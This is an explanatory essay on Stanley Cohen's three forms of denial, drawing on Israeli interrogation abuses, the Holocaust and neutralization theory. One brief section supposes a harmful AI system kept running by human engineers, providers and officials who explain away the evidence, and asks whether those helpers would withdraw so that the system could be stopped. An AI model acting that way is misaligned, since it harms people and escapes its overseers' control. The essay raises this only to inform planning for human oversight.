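# Stanley Cohen's three forms of denial: literal, interpretive and implicatory

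## Stanley Cohen's question and the historical background

Stanley Cohen (1942–2013) was a South African-born sociologist who spent the later part of his career asking what people do with their knowledge of other people's suffering. He thought that they very often deny it. In *States of Denial*, Cohen (2001) sorted these denials by what the person denies. In literal denial, a person claims that the thing did not happen or that they did not know of it. For example, a mother hears from a social worker that her husband has abused their daughter and answers that the girl is making it up. In interpretive denial, the person admits that something happened but describes it as something less serious, as when an alcoholic calls himself a social drinker. In implicatory denial, the person accepts the facts and their usual meaning but refuses what follows from them. For example, a passenger on the underground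 watches a mugging, knows that it is a mugging, and decides that someone else will deal with it.

Cohen called the opposite of denial "acknowledgement", which means taking in the facts, seeing that they matter and acting accordingly. He was not entirely happy with either term. He thought "denial" was grossly ambiguous, but he never found a better word.

### From Johannesburg to *States of Denial*

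Cohen grew up in a comfortable Jewish family in Johannesburg under apartheid. He traced his interest in denial to a winter night in the mid-1950s, when he was twelve or thirteen. His father was away on business, and the family had hired an elderly Zulu man as a night watchman, with the job title "Night Watch Boy". From the window, Cohen saw the man huddled over a charcoal fire, rubbing his hands. Cohen then got into his own bed, which had flannel sheets and a hot water bottle, and began to wonder why the man was outside while he was inside. He did not remember doing anything about it, and wrote that he almost certainly just fell asleep. But the unease kept returning. He knew that something was deeply wrong but could not live with that knowledge in mind all the time, and his awareness of it came and went without his choosing.

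Later he puzzled over the other white people he had grown up with, who read the same newspapers and walked the same streets. Perhaps they did not see the horrors of apartheid. Or perhaps they saw exactly what he saw and did not care, or saw nothing wrong in it. These very different states of mind are hard to tell apart from the outside.

It is also unclear how far Cohen acted on what he knew. Taylor's 2004 interview, *The other side of the street*, describes Cohen and his future wife Ruth as student activists against apartheid. Rock's 2014 memoir for the British Academy, *Stanley Cohen*, quotes a contrary account from Cohen's oldest friend, the anthropologist Adam Kuper. Kuper remembered Cohen as one of a set of young Zionists who thought the situation terrible, opposed it, and planned to leave for Israel.

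He went to England first, in 1963, where he worked as a psychiatric social worker, took a doctorate at the London School of Economics and made his name with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the public reaction to two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. A moral panic is, roughly, alarm that newspapers, politicians and experts build up around a supposed threat. His later subject, denial, was nearly the reverse. Rock remarks that when officials redescribe torture to calm the public, they produce the opposite of a moral panic.

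Cohen moved with his family to Israel in 1980 by his own account, or 1981 by Rock's, and taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He told Taylor that before he went he had somehow not taken in what the country was like: "maybe now I'd call it denial". Life there made the South African puzzle harder, because ignorance explained so little. During the intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, human rights groups and good journalists reported beatings, house demolitions and detention without trial. Nearly every Israeli also served in the army or had a husband, son or neighbour on reserve duty, and very few of these soldiers kept quiet about what they did. Yet most of the liberals Cohen expected to protest did not. In 1988 he gave a lecture about them to an audience of Israeli and Palestinian psychologists and social workers. He described these liberals as the first to condemn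 racism in South Africa or Chile, but reluctant to engage with the politics of their own country.

Cohen wrote a 1991 report on torture with Daphna Golan for the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem, and the public response made him doubt that more and better information would change much. He told Taylor that human rights organisations run on the belief that people would act if they had the full facts, but that people do have the facts and still do nothing. Hudson, in *Professor Stanley Cohen*, sees Cohen's condemnation of torture as the point where he moved, in his own phrase, from doing criminology to doing human rights.

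Cohen put the problem to other criminologists in a 1992 lecture in Melbourne, which he published the next year as "Human rights and crimes of the state: the culture of denial". In it he described how governments retreat from saying that nothing happened to saying that what happened was something else, and then to saying that it was justified. But his three forms of denial in 1993 were denial of the past, literal denial and implicatory denial. By 2001 he had replaced denial of the past with interpretive denial, and he classified denials separately by whether the events were past or present.

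Between the article and the book, Cohen studied how organisations such as Amnesty International pass on news of abuses, interviewing about fifty human rights and aid workers and twenty journalists. He then read Freud, and after that read extensively about the Holocaust. He had intended to write only about observers, but the material kept leading him to perpetrators and victims as well. The book won the British Academy Book Prize in 2002.

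One friendly critic, Noam Chomsky, liked the political parts of Cohen's work but could not see the point of the psychology. He asked whether it matters to a Vietnamese peasant about to be bombed that the man who ordered the bombing is in denial. Cohen, retelling this to Taylor, said he could not help being curious about these inner states and saw no other way to deal with how people both know and don't know. A more practical answer is that the peasant dies either way, but what might prevent the next bomb depends on the state of mind of the people who would drop it. Telling people the facts may work if they lack them, but not if they already know the facts and call them something else. Arguing about what to call them will not change someone who already uses the right name and carries on.

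### Perpetrators, bystanders and victims

A perpetrator takes part in the harm and a victim suffers it. A bystander, whom Cohen often calls the observer, knows of the harm or could easily know, but neither takes part in it nor suffers it. People in all three roles deny things, for different reasons. Among people who are themselves in danger, Cohen mentions those at high risk of HIV who deny that they are vulnerable, and terminally ill patients, whose false hopes help them go on living and may do no harm.

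The New World's *Everyday Philosophy*, a newspaper column on Cohen's book, discusses his distinction between internal bystanders, who are close to the harm, and external bystanders, who learn about it from the media. The columnist was eating in central London when a man began shouting at a waitress on the pavement outside. She was in tears, but two groups at tables a few feet away went on talking and did not look up. The columnist finds the passivity of people nearby harder to explain, since they have much richer evidence than any news report could give them. The columnist concedes, however, that the diners may simply have been afraid of making things worse, which would not be a form of denial.

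Some perpetrators know of the harm they have done and approve of it, so they have no need to deny it. In a review of *States of Denial*, Hamm (2002) draws attention to Cohen's remarks on religious zealots and others who accept no morality outside their own ideology. They can face what they have done because it does not trouble them. When perpetrators speak calmly about their actions, they may therefore be expressing approval rather than denial.

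The roles also overlap. Genocide requires many people who never touch a weapon. A clerk who types the lists for a deportation train doesn't shoot the passengers, but he does too much to be called a bystander. "Helper" is a better word, if that means someone who keeps giving labour, access, money or public defence to a harmful project after evidence of the harm has reached them. Helpers have a motive for denial that a distant newspaper reader lacks, because admitting the harm means admitting their share in it.

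### Degrees of knowing

Calling the sentence "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the speaker did know. Cohen calls this the denial paradox. It is hard to handle because knowing is not all-or-nothing. A person may hear a rumour without believing it, believe it without grasping the whole it is part of, or grasp the whole without ever saying so aloud.

People can hear about atrocities without believing the reports. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Difference between Knowing and Believing* describes how the Dutch theologian Willem Visser 't Hooft, who led the World Council of Churches in its early years, took reports of German atrocities for war propaganda until he heard an eyewitness. He wrote that he then had no excuse for shutting his mind and "had to do something about it". He believed that a considerable number of people in Germany, and in occupied, Allied and neutral countries, had heard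 stories of mass killing, but that the stories had no effect because they seemed too improbable. He thought it was possible to live in "a twilight between knowing and not knowing".

In 1943 Jan Karski, an eyewitness and courier for the Polish underground, told Felix Frankfurter, a Jewish justice of the US Supreme Court, what was happening to the Jews of occupied Poland. Frankfurter asked some technical questions and then said, "I am unable to believe what you have told me." When a Polish diplomat asked whether he thought Karski was lying, Frankfurter replied that he had not said that, and that there was a difference. Karski was recalling this exchange about half a century later, when Stanford News quoted him at age 81. If his account is right, Frankfurter could not take in the testimony even though he trusted the witness.

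Other people believe each piece of information but never connect them. Forty years after the war, the American historian Gordon Horwitz interviewed villagers who had lived around Mauthausen, a concentration camp in Austria. Cohen reports that many said they had seen the smoke and heard rumours about the camp's purpose, but could not "put together" what they had. They had not asked many questions either. Some of this looks like wilful ignorance, which is choosing not to find out something one suspects would be unwelcome. The villagers' accounts may also have become more flattering to them over forty years, and we cannot tell which explanation is right from interviews held so late.

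Saying the thing aloud is a separate matter, and it does not always come last. In a passage that Cohen places at the front of the book, George Orwell wrote that an unbearable fact may "enter into every calculation and yet never be admitted as a fact", even privately. Families do this with a father's violence, and whole societies do it with open secrets, which everyone knows about and nobody openly discusses. Avoiding a subject so reliably requires some knowledge of it.

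### The Holocaust in outline

Much of the best evidence on denial comes from Nazi Germany, because historians can compare what Germans said afterwards with documents from the time. The comparison has to take dates into account, since nobody in 1941 could have known about events that began in 1942.

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. The Einsatzgruppen, mobile units of SS and police, followed the army and began to shoot Jews near where they lived, together with other German forces and local auxiliaries. At first they killed mostly men, but by the end of the summer they were killing whole communities. Late that year, men under the SS commander Friedrich Jeckeln shot about 25,000 people, most of them Latvian Jews, outside Riga.

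In October 1941 the regime began systematically deporting Jews from Germany itself by train to ghettos in the east, such as Łódź, Minsk and Riga. Neighbours could see them leave, but it was harder to see what happened to them after they arrived.

Most of the killing in the extermination camps, all of which were in occupied or annexed Poland, took place from 1942 onwards. It began at Chełmno, with gas vans, in December 1941. Bełżec, Sobibór, Treblinka and the gas chambers of Auschwitz-Birkenau followed during 1942. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews, of whom about 2.7 million died after deportation to these camps.

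Hamm quotes Cohen's remark that the Holocaust "was already being denied as it happened". Officials wrote of "special actions" and of deportation to "work camps". From 1942 the SS officer Paul Blobel ran an operation to remove the traces of the mass shootings. His units dug up and burned bodies, including those outside Riga in 1943. In October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke openly to senior SS men about the extermination of the Jewish people and told them that they would never discuss it in public.

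After the war many Germans said *davon haben wir nichts gewusst*, "we knew nothing about that". Cohen counts "we didn't know" among the clichés that bystanders everywhere took from the Nazi period. The word "that" in the German sentence is ambiguous. Someone who had watched Jewish neighbours leave for the station in 1941, and had heard from a cousin on leave about shootings in Ukraine, might truthfully say that they had never heard of a gas chamber. But if "that" meant the murder of the Jews, the same person would be denying much of what they knew.

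### Why the question now reaches AI

An AI system that did serious harm would probably still need, at least for a time, engineers to maintain it, companies to rent it computers, officials to give it access to public systems, and spokespeople to defend it. Most of these people would have started in good faith. Evidence of the harm would reach them in pieces, through incident reports, leaked test results and complaints from critics they already distrusted, and they would have a reason to doubt each piece or to call it something milder. Anyone planning how to stop such a system needs to know whether these helpers would leave once the evidence was good enough. Assuming they would leave relies on the idea Cohen came to doubt in Jerusalem, that people would act "if only they knew".

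## The three forms of denial and how to tell them apart

The three forms of denial differ in how much the speaker concedes, so a listener can usually tell them apart. In literal denial, the speaker does not accept the facts. In interpretive denial, the speaker accepts the facts but not the usual description of them. In implicatory denial, the speaker accepts both the facts and the description but not what normally follows, such as being disturbed, admitting responsibility or doing something about it. A person who honestly accepts all three has acknowledged the matter.

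Cohen's examples of literal denial include both "there was no massacre" and "we didn't notice anything", which take different evidence to disprove. A mass grave disproves a mayor's claim that nobody died, but not a claim that he never heard about the killings.

One of Cohen's examples of interpretive denial is President Clinton, who first denied that anything had happened with Monica Lewinsky, then conceded "inappropriate behaviour" that he said was not sexual relations. Cohen's examples from public life include "population exchange" for ethnic cleansing, "collateral damage" for the killing of civilians and "moderate physical pressure" for torture. The choice of words matters because laws and moral rules apply to kinds of event. A government that admits to torture has admitted to a crime, while "moderate physical pressure" sounds like something a supervisor could approve.

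In Cohen's definition, interpretive denial gives the facts a different meaning from the one that seems apparent to others, but the others are sometimes wrong. Lawyers, for example, can disagree honestly about whether a massacre amounts to genocide. A rough test for denial is whether the speaker would still use the milder word if an enemy did the same thing to the speaker's own side.

Cohen used "implicatory denial", which he called a clumsy neologism, for responses ranging from a bare "so what?" to long and quite believable stories about why the speaker could not have helped. People know that children are starving in Somalia or that soldiers are raping women in Bosnia, but they neither feel disturbed nor see any call to act. Someone may cry at pictures of a famine and give nothing, or send a cheque without feeling much. Cohen thought that action mattered more than feeling when the suffering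 was public.

### The report on torture

Cohen met all three forms of denial in the reactions to his own work. In March 1991 B'Tselem published *The Interrogation of Palestinians During the Intifada*, by Cohen and Golan (1991). A year later Cohen and Golan (1992) published a follow-up with the same title. It summarises their findings and records who responded and how.

They had interviewed 41 Palestinian men whom Israeli forces had interrogated during the previous year. Most of the interrogators came from the General Security Service, or Shin Bet. Nearly all the men described the same routine, which included hooding, sleep deprivation, confinement in tiny cells and hours or days tied up in painful positions. Interrogators had beaten all but one of them. Fifteen had lost consciousness from the beatings, and eleven had needed treatment in outside hospitals. The authorities had not convicted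 or even suspected any of the 41 of serious terrorist activity, and they released eleven without charge.

Terrorism mattered because it was the official reason for allowing force. In 1987 a commission led by the judge Moshe Landau found that Shin Bet agents had lied to the courts for sixteen years about how they obtained confessions. It condemned the lying but approved "moderate physical pressure", within guidelines it kept secret.

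Cohen later sorted the official and mainstream reactions to the 1991 report into four kinds. The claim that torture doesn't happen is literal denial. The claim that something does happen, but it isn't torture, is interpretive. The claim that it was justified is implicatory, because the speaker no longer disputes the facts and rejects only the conclusion that someone did wrong. The remaining reaction, that the organisation reporting torture is biased, manipulated or gullible, is harder to classify. A biased organisation can still be right, so the attack denies nothing by itself, but it gives people a reason not to look at the evidence.

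The purest literal denial came from Shlomo Goren, a former chief rabbi of Israel. He told the newspaper *Ha'aretz* that Jews were incapable of doing anything bad, particularly the "holy and pure" ones who worked for the Shin Bet. If Goren meant this, no testimony could have changed his mind. *Ha'aretz* had interviewed eleven right-wing public figures about the report, and apparently only three had read it.

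The Ministry of Justice was more careful, complaining that the report lacked "complete and identifying details" to which it could respond. This objection was unfair, because the State Attorney's Office already had fourteen complaints with full names and identity numbers, some from before 1990. According to JTA's *Three Inquiries Look at Charges Israeli Security Abused Arabs*, the army also rejected the allegations at first, but its new chief of staff ordered an inquiry seven weeks after the report was published. The inquiry examined sixteen complaints against army interrogators and recommended that the military police pursue eight of them, which made it difficult for the army to maintain that nothing had happened.

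Much of the argument was about words. Human Rights Watch observed that Israel had neither directly denied the practices nor publicly explained how they fitted with the international ban on torture. Renaming also happened at a much lower level. Cohen and Golan quote an army medical orderly who remembered an interrogator bringing him an injured prisoner. The interrogator said the man had bruised himself on the door frame and told the orderly to write down "redness, not swelling". If the bruise really came from a beating, blaming the door frame was literal denial, and calling the injury "redness" was interpretive denial.

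General Shlomo Gazit, a former head of military intelligence, conceded far more. He called the report a "worthless blessing" because he thought it addressed the wrong problem, not because its claims were incorrect. The real problem, in his view, was Israeli rule over a large Arab population, and while that lasted both sides would behave in ugly and unjustified ways. He even imagined readers in a hundred years being appalled by the horrific acts in the report. But he agreed, "in sorrow", with the Landau Commission's instructions. He assumed that these did not permit beatings or torture, so he did not have to ask whether the beatings were policy.

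### Several denials at once

Landau answered in an open letter to a mass-circulation daily. He wrote that nobody could rely on the testimony of Palestinian detainees, who were part of a campaign against the state. He also wrote that international law forbids only severe suffering, which his commission had clearly prohibited. He added that publishing the secret guidelines would make interrogations less effective, and that the report had helped Israel's enemies. In one letter, he disputed the facts, defended the milder description and resisted a practical consequence.

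Cohen and Golan replied that Landau had to choose between three positions. The first was that interrogators did not use these methods and the detainees had made them up. The second was that interrogators used them and the guidelines allowed it, in which case "moderate" had a very strange meaning. The third was that interrogators used them and the guidelines forbade it, in which case Landau should denounce them and support an independent inquiry. The newspaper refused to print the reply. The three positions closely follow the sorting questions, and each would have committed Landau to something his letter left open.

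Saying both "it didn't happen" and "it was justified" about the same beating is contradictory, unless the speaker means "it didn't happen, and even if it did, it was justified". Lawyers often argue this way. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018) explain why this position is comfortable. They collected 1,251 different excuses and justifications and arranged them by how much each one concedes. A person who disputes the facts can still fall back on disputing the rule, then on blaming circumstances, and finally on blaming their own weakness. Someone who starts by pleading weakness has no further excuse to fall back on. Many people don't go through these steps in order.

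Kaptein and van Helvoort also checked whether other people would sort excuses the same way. They gave nine academics and practitioners 30 examples and brief descriptions of 60 narrow types, and the panel chose the same type as they had in 85% of cases. This is encouraging, but the test used their own scheme rather than Cohen's, and its examples were single sentences, which are much easier to sort than a letter like Landau's.

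Cohen thought that combining denials did more than give people fallback positions. Hamm (2002) quotes him as saying that literal denial and ideological justification have to occur together, and that this is "essential" for perpetrators at the time, for later official rhetoric and for bystanders. His example is the military junta that ruled Argentina in the late 1970s. The junta's agents abducted and killed its opponents in secret, while in public it denied this and spoke of a final battle to defend Western and Christian civilisation. Denial alone would have left the men who carried out the killings with no justification for doing so, and justifying the killings openly would have meant admitting to them. With both, the killers had a cause, foreign governments had no admission to act on, and an Argentine who preferred not to think about it could believe that nobody had disappeared, or that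 those who had disappeared deserved it.

### Lies, ignorance and half-knowledge

Cohen distinguishes what a person denies from what they privately know, which he calls the psychological status of the denial. He sees three main possibilities: the statement may be true, it may be a lie, or the speaker may be in some state between the two, knowing and not knowing at the same time. He also counts wilful ignorance as a conscious form of denial. Someone who takes a different route to work to avoid seeing homeless people begging hasn't lied, but their ignorance is partly their own doing.

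People can use any of the three forms with varying degrees of honesty. A literal denial may come from ignorance, self-deception or deliberate lying. In interpretive denial, a person who says "transfer of populations" may not grasp what the event means to everyone else, or may have chosen the phrase to avoid legal consequences. With implicatory denial, Cohen was struck by the "mystifying degrees of sincerity" with which people offer banal excuses.

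The denial paradox arises when we treat denial as a state between knowing and not knowing. Suppose a mother says she didn't know her daughter was being abused. If she was fully aware of it, she is lying. "Denial" describes something other than lying only if she knew in one sense and did not know in another, and it is not obvious how that is possible.

Cohen reviews several explanations of denial. In psychoanalysis, an unconscious defence stops an unbearable thought from reaching awareness. Cognitive psychologists describe something like a filter, which screens out threatening information before the person attends to it. Some compare this to blindsight, a neurological condition in which people respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre thought the psychoanalytic version only moved the problem to another part of the mind, since whatever hides a thought has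 to know what it is hiding. He held that people deceive themselves consciously, which he called bad faith. Cohen asks how people could then lie to themselves.

We can sort most denials without answering this question. The paradox is sharpest for literal denial, especially the claim not to have known. Someone who says "it was only moderate pressure" has admitted that something happened, so the remaining doubt is whether they believe the milder description. Cohen says that knowledge is not at issue in implicatory denial. He also thought that official denials seldom needed a subtle psychological explanation, because most of them were cynical and transparent. He was more interested in half-knowing among the ordinary public.

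### Personal, official and cultural denial

Cohen also asked who organises a denial. Some denials are personal, as when a patient forgets that a doctor has told them they have terminal cancer. Others are official, backed by a state's resources. Turkish governments have denied for decades that the mass killing of Armenians during the First World War was genocide or even deliberate. Cultural denial lies between these. People reach an unwritten agreement about what to mention, without official instructions. Families and professions do this too. For example, police officers who would never forge a record may still regard talking to outsiders as snitching.

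After the B'Tselem report, the Israeli authorities provided a good example of official denial. The Ministry of Justice and the Shin Bet set up a joint committee on interrogation methods, but kept its members' names secret, refused to hear outside witnesses and published no findings. One result did emerge, in a letter to a lawyer who had complained two years earlier about the interrogation of Nasser a-Sheikh Ali. Interrogators had beaten and threatened him for fourteen days, during which he learned that his brother had died under interrogation. The four-sentence letter said that interrogators had used "extraordinary measures" against her client and that the authorities had taken disciplinary steps. The letter acknowledged the facts in general terms, but a reader who didn't know the case couldn't tell from it what the interrogators had done.

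Official language also spreads into ordinary speech. Dan Margalit, a well-known liberal journalist, wrote that some Palestinians in a passing car had harassed a group of girls in Jerusalem, including his daughter. He said that the Shin Bet could try to find the gang using as much "moderate physical pressure" as the Landau Commission allowed. The commission had approved the practice for fighting terrorism, but within four years Margalit was recommending it for a case of street harassment.

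Over the following years, Cohen saw something closer to cultural denial in Jerusalem. The central police compound, where the Shin Bet interrogated people, backs on to Jaffa Road, one of the city's main streets, and officers drank coffee in the cafés nearby. In April 1995, interrogators there shook a Palestinian suspect, Abed al-Samad Harizat, so violently that he died. The High Court declined to declare shaking illegal. The next day, Cohen overheard two bus passengers casually arguing about what the lawyers meant by the Hebrew word for shaking. They weren't hiding anything, and nobody had told them what to think. The public had gone from refusing to admit that torture existed to finding it predictable, which Cohen did not consider an improvement.

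Some of the people who had asked questions also changed. In 1991 David Libai, who chaired the parliamentary committee on state oversight, said he would summon the head of the Shin Bet. Nine months later the subcommittee created for this purpose had not met. By 1994 Libai was justice minister, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported him saying that even the service's new methods fell within the Landau guidelines. In the same article, B'Tselem's director, Yizhar Be'er, said that nearly everyone in Israel thought any method was justified in a "ticking bomb" case, an imagined case in which only a quick confession can save lives. He said people had lately begun to call their whole situation a ticking bomb.

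### Excuses that keep the rule

The vocabulary of these excuses is older than Cohen's book. In 1957 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza published a theory about juvenile delinquents. The delinquents it described accepted ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against stealing, but treated each rule as what Sykes and Matza called a "qualified guide", with exceptions that covered their own case. Sykes and Matza named these exceptions techniques of neutralization and identified five. As Kaptein and van Helvoort explain, Sykes and Matza preferred "neutralization" to "rationalization" because they thought the excuse often came before the offence and made it possible.

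Cohen applied the five techniques to atrocities and added two of his own, one at each end. Denial of knowledge is the claim not to have known what one did or what others nearby were doing. Moral indifference is the absence of any appeal to ordinary morality. The seven fit the three forms of denial only roughly:

| Technique | What a speaker might say | Form of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of knowledge (Cohen) | "I had no idea what went on in there" | Literal |
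| Denial of injury | "Nobody was really hurt" | Literal or interpretive |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming" | Interpretive or implicatory |
| Denial of responsibility | "I had my orders" | Implicatory |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "The critics are hypocrites" | Implicatory, or literal if the charge is lying |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I owed it to my unit" | Implicatory |
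| Moral indifference (Cohen) | "Why would that be wrong?" | None |

Most of the original techniques are implicatory because delinquents had usually been caught. A boy caught breaking a window gains little by denying that he broke it. States and their officials have much more control over what outsiders can see, so they use literal denial more often.

The techniques are easy to confuse. Martin, in a short review of *States of Denial*, illustrates denial of responsibility with the words "I don't know a thing about it". But that is a claim of ignorance, whereas a guard who says he was following orders admits that he knew what was happening. A critic can answer a claim of ignorance with evidence of what the guard saw, but to answer a guard who says he was following orders, the critic has to show that he could have refused.

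Denial of the victim can be interpretive or implicatory, depending on how the speaker treats the harm. Someone who says "That wasn't an assault, it was a punishment" changes the description, which is interpretive denial. Someone who says "Yes, it was a brutal assault, and he deserved it" accepts the description but rejects the reason for sympathy, which is implicatory denial.

### Denials that are true

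Some people who say they didn't know are telling the truth, and counting every such statement as evidence of denial would make a theory of denial useless. Cohen acknowledged that governments and individuals are often perfectly justified in saying that something didn't happen, or happened without their knowledge. But he uses the word "denial" inconsistently. The denial paradox depends on reserving the word for people who did know, yet a few pages later he lists genuine ignorance as something a literal denial may turn out to be.

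The best solution is to treat "literal denial" as a description of what someone says, and to ask for separate evidence before concluding that the person knew. Hamm quotes Cohen's list of what affects public knowledge of atrocities, which includes the political setting, the length of the conflict, control over the media, how visible and widespread the events are, and the share of the population that takes part. Human Rights Watch argued similarly that Israel's political leaders "cannot claim ignorance" that ill-treatment was normal in interrogation centres, because there were too many victims and the abuses were too systematic. This argument is strong for ministers, who were responsible for the interrogators, but much weaker for a passenger on a Jerusalem bus in early 1991.

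A reader could also have had some honest doubts about the report itself. Cohen and Golan found their interviewees through lawyers and human rights organisations, from a list of 60 people who had already alleged ill-treatment, and did not vouch for every detail. They estimated that interrogators had used such methods on 1,500 to 2,000 Palestinians in each of the first three years of the uprising. Readers could reasonably have distrusted that figure, and it was wrong. A year later, Cohen and Golan thought the true number was closer to 5,000.

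Someone with honest doubts usually wants to resolve them. Sixteen members of parliament wrote to the prime minister asking him to confirm or deny the report's findings. The public figures who dismissed the report without reading it showed no such curiosity. This makes simple ignorance a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't prove that they secretly knew the report was true.

### Inaction that is not denial

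Implicatory denial seems too broad a category. Nearly everyone in a rich country knows that children elsewhere are dying of preventable diseases, yet spends most of the day on something else. If this is implicatory denial, then the whole population is in denial nearly all the time, and the term doesn't distinguish one person from another. Cohen partly admits the problem when he says that the term "stretches words" and that people can care intensely and still remain silent. An observer may be unable to tell such silence from indifference.

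Cohen suggests that not every excuse for doing nothing is implicatory denial. There may be nothing you can do about death squads in Colombia, and trying to stop a mugging may be stupid. He treats the excuse differently when you know what you should do, have the means to do it and run no risk. This distinction helps, but "no risk" is too strict. Nearly everything worth doing carries some risk or loss, and under this test a clerk who would lose an afternoon's pay by reporting a beating could never be in implicatory denial about it.

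A better test is the reason the person gives for not acting. A soldier who says "they would have shot me" hasn't denied anything if they would have, and if he accepts that the act was wrong and that he ought to have stopped it. An employee who says "I need the salary" may be selfish but is being candid. Implicatory denial begins when the stated reason doesn't hold up, or when the person uses it to conclude that there was never anything for them to do. On this view, inaction alone is not enough to show denial, so a person who has said nothing should stay unclassified.

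General Gazit's argument shows how to apply this. He may well have been right that abuses would continue in some form until there was a political settlement. But some of Cohen and Golan's ten recommendations were modest. They wanted the army to bring detainees before a judge within 48 hours, as Israeli law already required for suspects inside Israel, and they wanted courts to admit only statements made in Arabic. Israel could have adopted both measures that month, without waiting for peace. Gazit treated them as if they were as hopeless as ending the abuses altogether, which nobody could do quickly.

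### People who approve

Cohen's scheme is hardest to apply to perpetrators who approve of what they did, such as the religious zealots he discusses. Hamm quotes Cohen as saying that their crimes "do not require any neutralization". In Sykes and Matza's terms, these perpetrators are not making an exception to the rule, because they never accepted it. We will misclassify this endorsement if we use only the three questions, so we also need to ask whether the speaker thinks there was anything wrong with the act.

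Cohen treated such people as special cases, but later writers think the attitude is much more common. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, argues that mass killings usually look "morally defensible" to those who carry them out. The perpetrators keep conventional morality but apply its familiar ideas about self-defence, criminal guilt and duty to people who are in fact harmless. His earlier article, *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, lists six ways in which ideologies make killing look defensible. They portray the victims as less than human, as guilty of great crimes or as a threat, and they portray the killing as unavoidable, as proof of good character or as justified by the much better future it will bring.

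Some of these closely resemble Sykes and Matza's techniques. Calling the victims guilty is close to denial of the victim, and calling the killing unavoidable is close to denial of responsibility. What Leader Maynard calls "virtuetalk" has no real counterpart among those excuses, because someone who praises killing as tough and soldierly isn't asking anyone to overlook it.

The disagreement is over whether perpetrators feel they have to get around the rule against killing. The Ottoman officials who organised the killing of the Armenians feared that Armenians would side with Russia, although, as Leader Maynard notes, the vast bulk of the Armenian population did not. An official who sincerely believed in the threat was disastrously mistaken and approved of what he was doing, but one who had good reason to know that the people in front of him were harmless, and still talked about the threat,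 was making a literal denial about the victims. Since both would have given the same speech, we have to ask whether a speaker accepts the facts about the victims as well as the facts about the killing.

Leader Maynard writes that most perpetrators fall somewhere between devotion and complete disinterest. They are often conflicted, and may have picked up the justification recently and believe only parts of it. That leaves much room for neutralization. *Who Was I to Stop the Killing?* (2017) applies Sykes and Matza's theory to perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, and treats the techniques both as excuses made after the killing and as something that made the killing easier to commit. The question in its title is an implicatory denial. The speaker agrees that there was killing and calls it that, and denies only that it was his responsibility to stop it.

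A person can also go from excusing violence to approving of it. Giner Sorolla, Leidner and Castano (2011) review research on how people overcome moral doubts about violence. One way is "morality shifting", in which a person comes to see the violence as a positive duty to protect the group and obey authority. Such a person starts with doubts but may end with none, and an interviewer who met them only then would record an untroubled believer. Leader Maynard points out that excuses also matter because mass killing takes many days, and a man who has found a way to live with one day's shooting is easier to send out the next day.

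Mixed motives make the forms even harder to tell apart. Fiske and Rai (2014), in *The prevailing wisdom*, argue that most violence is morally motivated, but that people usually have several conflicting motives. The politician Limor Livnat, whom *Ha'aretz* also interviewed about the torture report, may be an example. She said that "Zionism is above all", and that there would have been no Jewish state if a group like B'Tselem had existed when Israel was being founded. She seems to reject the standard by which Cohen and Golan were judging the interrogators. But according to Cohen and Golan, she also held that even reading the report would be contaminating, and it is hard to see why she would have minded reading it if nothing in it could have troubled her.

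## What wartime documents show that Germans knew

Historians can check what Germans said after the war only because informers, officials, diarists and judges left many records of what people were saying during it. But nearly all of these writers had reasons to slant their accounts.

Longerich (2006), in *Davon haben wir nichts gewusst!*, begins with the wording of "we knew nothing about that". He notes that people usually say "we" or "one", and seldom "I". They also tend to deny having *known*, which leaves open whether they had heard something or guessed. He regards the sentence as a collective defence that hardened over the years. On principle, he used only sources from the time and excluded memoirs. This avoids the problem with the Mauthausen villagers, who were recalling events from forty years earlier. But people who wrote nothing down appear in such sources only if someone else recorded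 what they said.

### Who was writing, and for whom

Mood reports, which were regular accounts of what people were saying, are the largest source. The Gestapo (the secret police), the SD (the SS security service), the courts, local administrations and the Nazi Party all wrote them, and a German-Israeli project has collected nearly four thousand that concern Jews. The SD's Stuttgart office told its informants to listen among family and friends, at work, on trams and workers' trains, at the hairdresser's and in pubs.

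Longerich thinks the many historians who have treated the reports as a crude early opinion poll are mistaken. The informants had no sampling method and mostly wrote down impressions, and their superiors disliked bad news. In 1936 Hermann Göring stopped the Gestapo's regular reports, partly because he feared that accounts of low morale would lower morale further. The Propaganda Ministry told its regional offices to deal with trivial grumbling themselves instead of reporting it. The SD's reputation for objectivity rests partly on a claim that Otto Ohlendorf, who ran its domestic reporting, made in May 1945 while offering his services to the occupying powers.

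Reporters also had to choose their words carefully. Bajohr (2016), in *Die Deutschen und die Judenverfolgung im Spiegel von Geheimberichten*, points out that they could not speculate about where policy was heading, so they kept to describing incidents. They called Hitler Youth officials who attacked Jews "young people" and the Holocaust the "evacuation of the Jews". But they avoided some euphemisms. When Nazis burned synagogues and attacked Jews across Germany in November 1938, official propaganda described the pogrom as spontaneous popular anger. Almost no reporter repeated the phrase. They called the pogrom the "Jewish action", a name that revealed that someone had organised it.

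Even a precise figure in a report can be hard to use. After the pogrom a mayor in Westphalia estimated that at least 60 per cent of local people felt sorry for the Jews or disliked what had happened. Schrafstetter and Steinweis, in *The German People and the Holocaust*, ask whether he had counted or guessed. He might have lowered the number to avoid looking like a poor Nazi, or raised it because he thought the pogrom stupid.

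Diarists had no superior to please, but they left things out too. Lore Walb, who was nineteen and admired the regime, wrote her last entry for 1938 on 6 November, three days before the pogrom. Almost sixty years later, as a retired journalist, she asked herself why she hadn't written about it. She concluded that she had known very well what happened and had sensed that it was a great crime, but that taking it in would have threatened everything she believed. A historian with only the diary would have no evidence that she knew. Her explanation is a very late memory, which Longerich excludes as evidence.

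Letters from the front had to pass a censor, and the soldiers who wrote them usually wanted to reassure someone, so they may have left out what they knew. The files of the special courts, which tried people for remarks against the regime, record talk from stairwells and shops that was never meant to reach the authorities, but often in the version of whoever denounced the speaker. According to *Die Deutschen und die Judenvernichtung* (2006), by the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, denouncers acted from private motives more often than ideological ones, so some of the remarks may be inventions.

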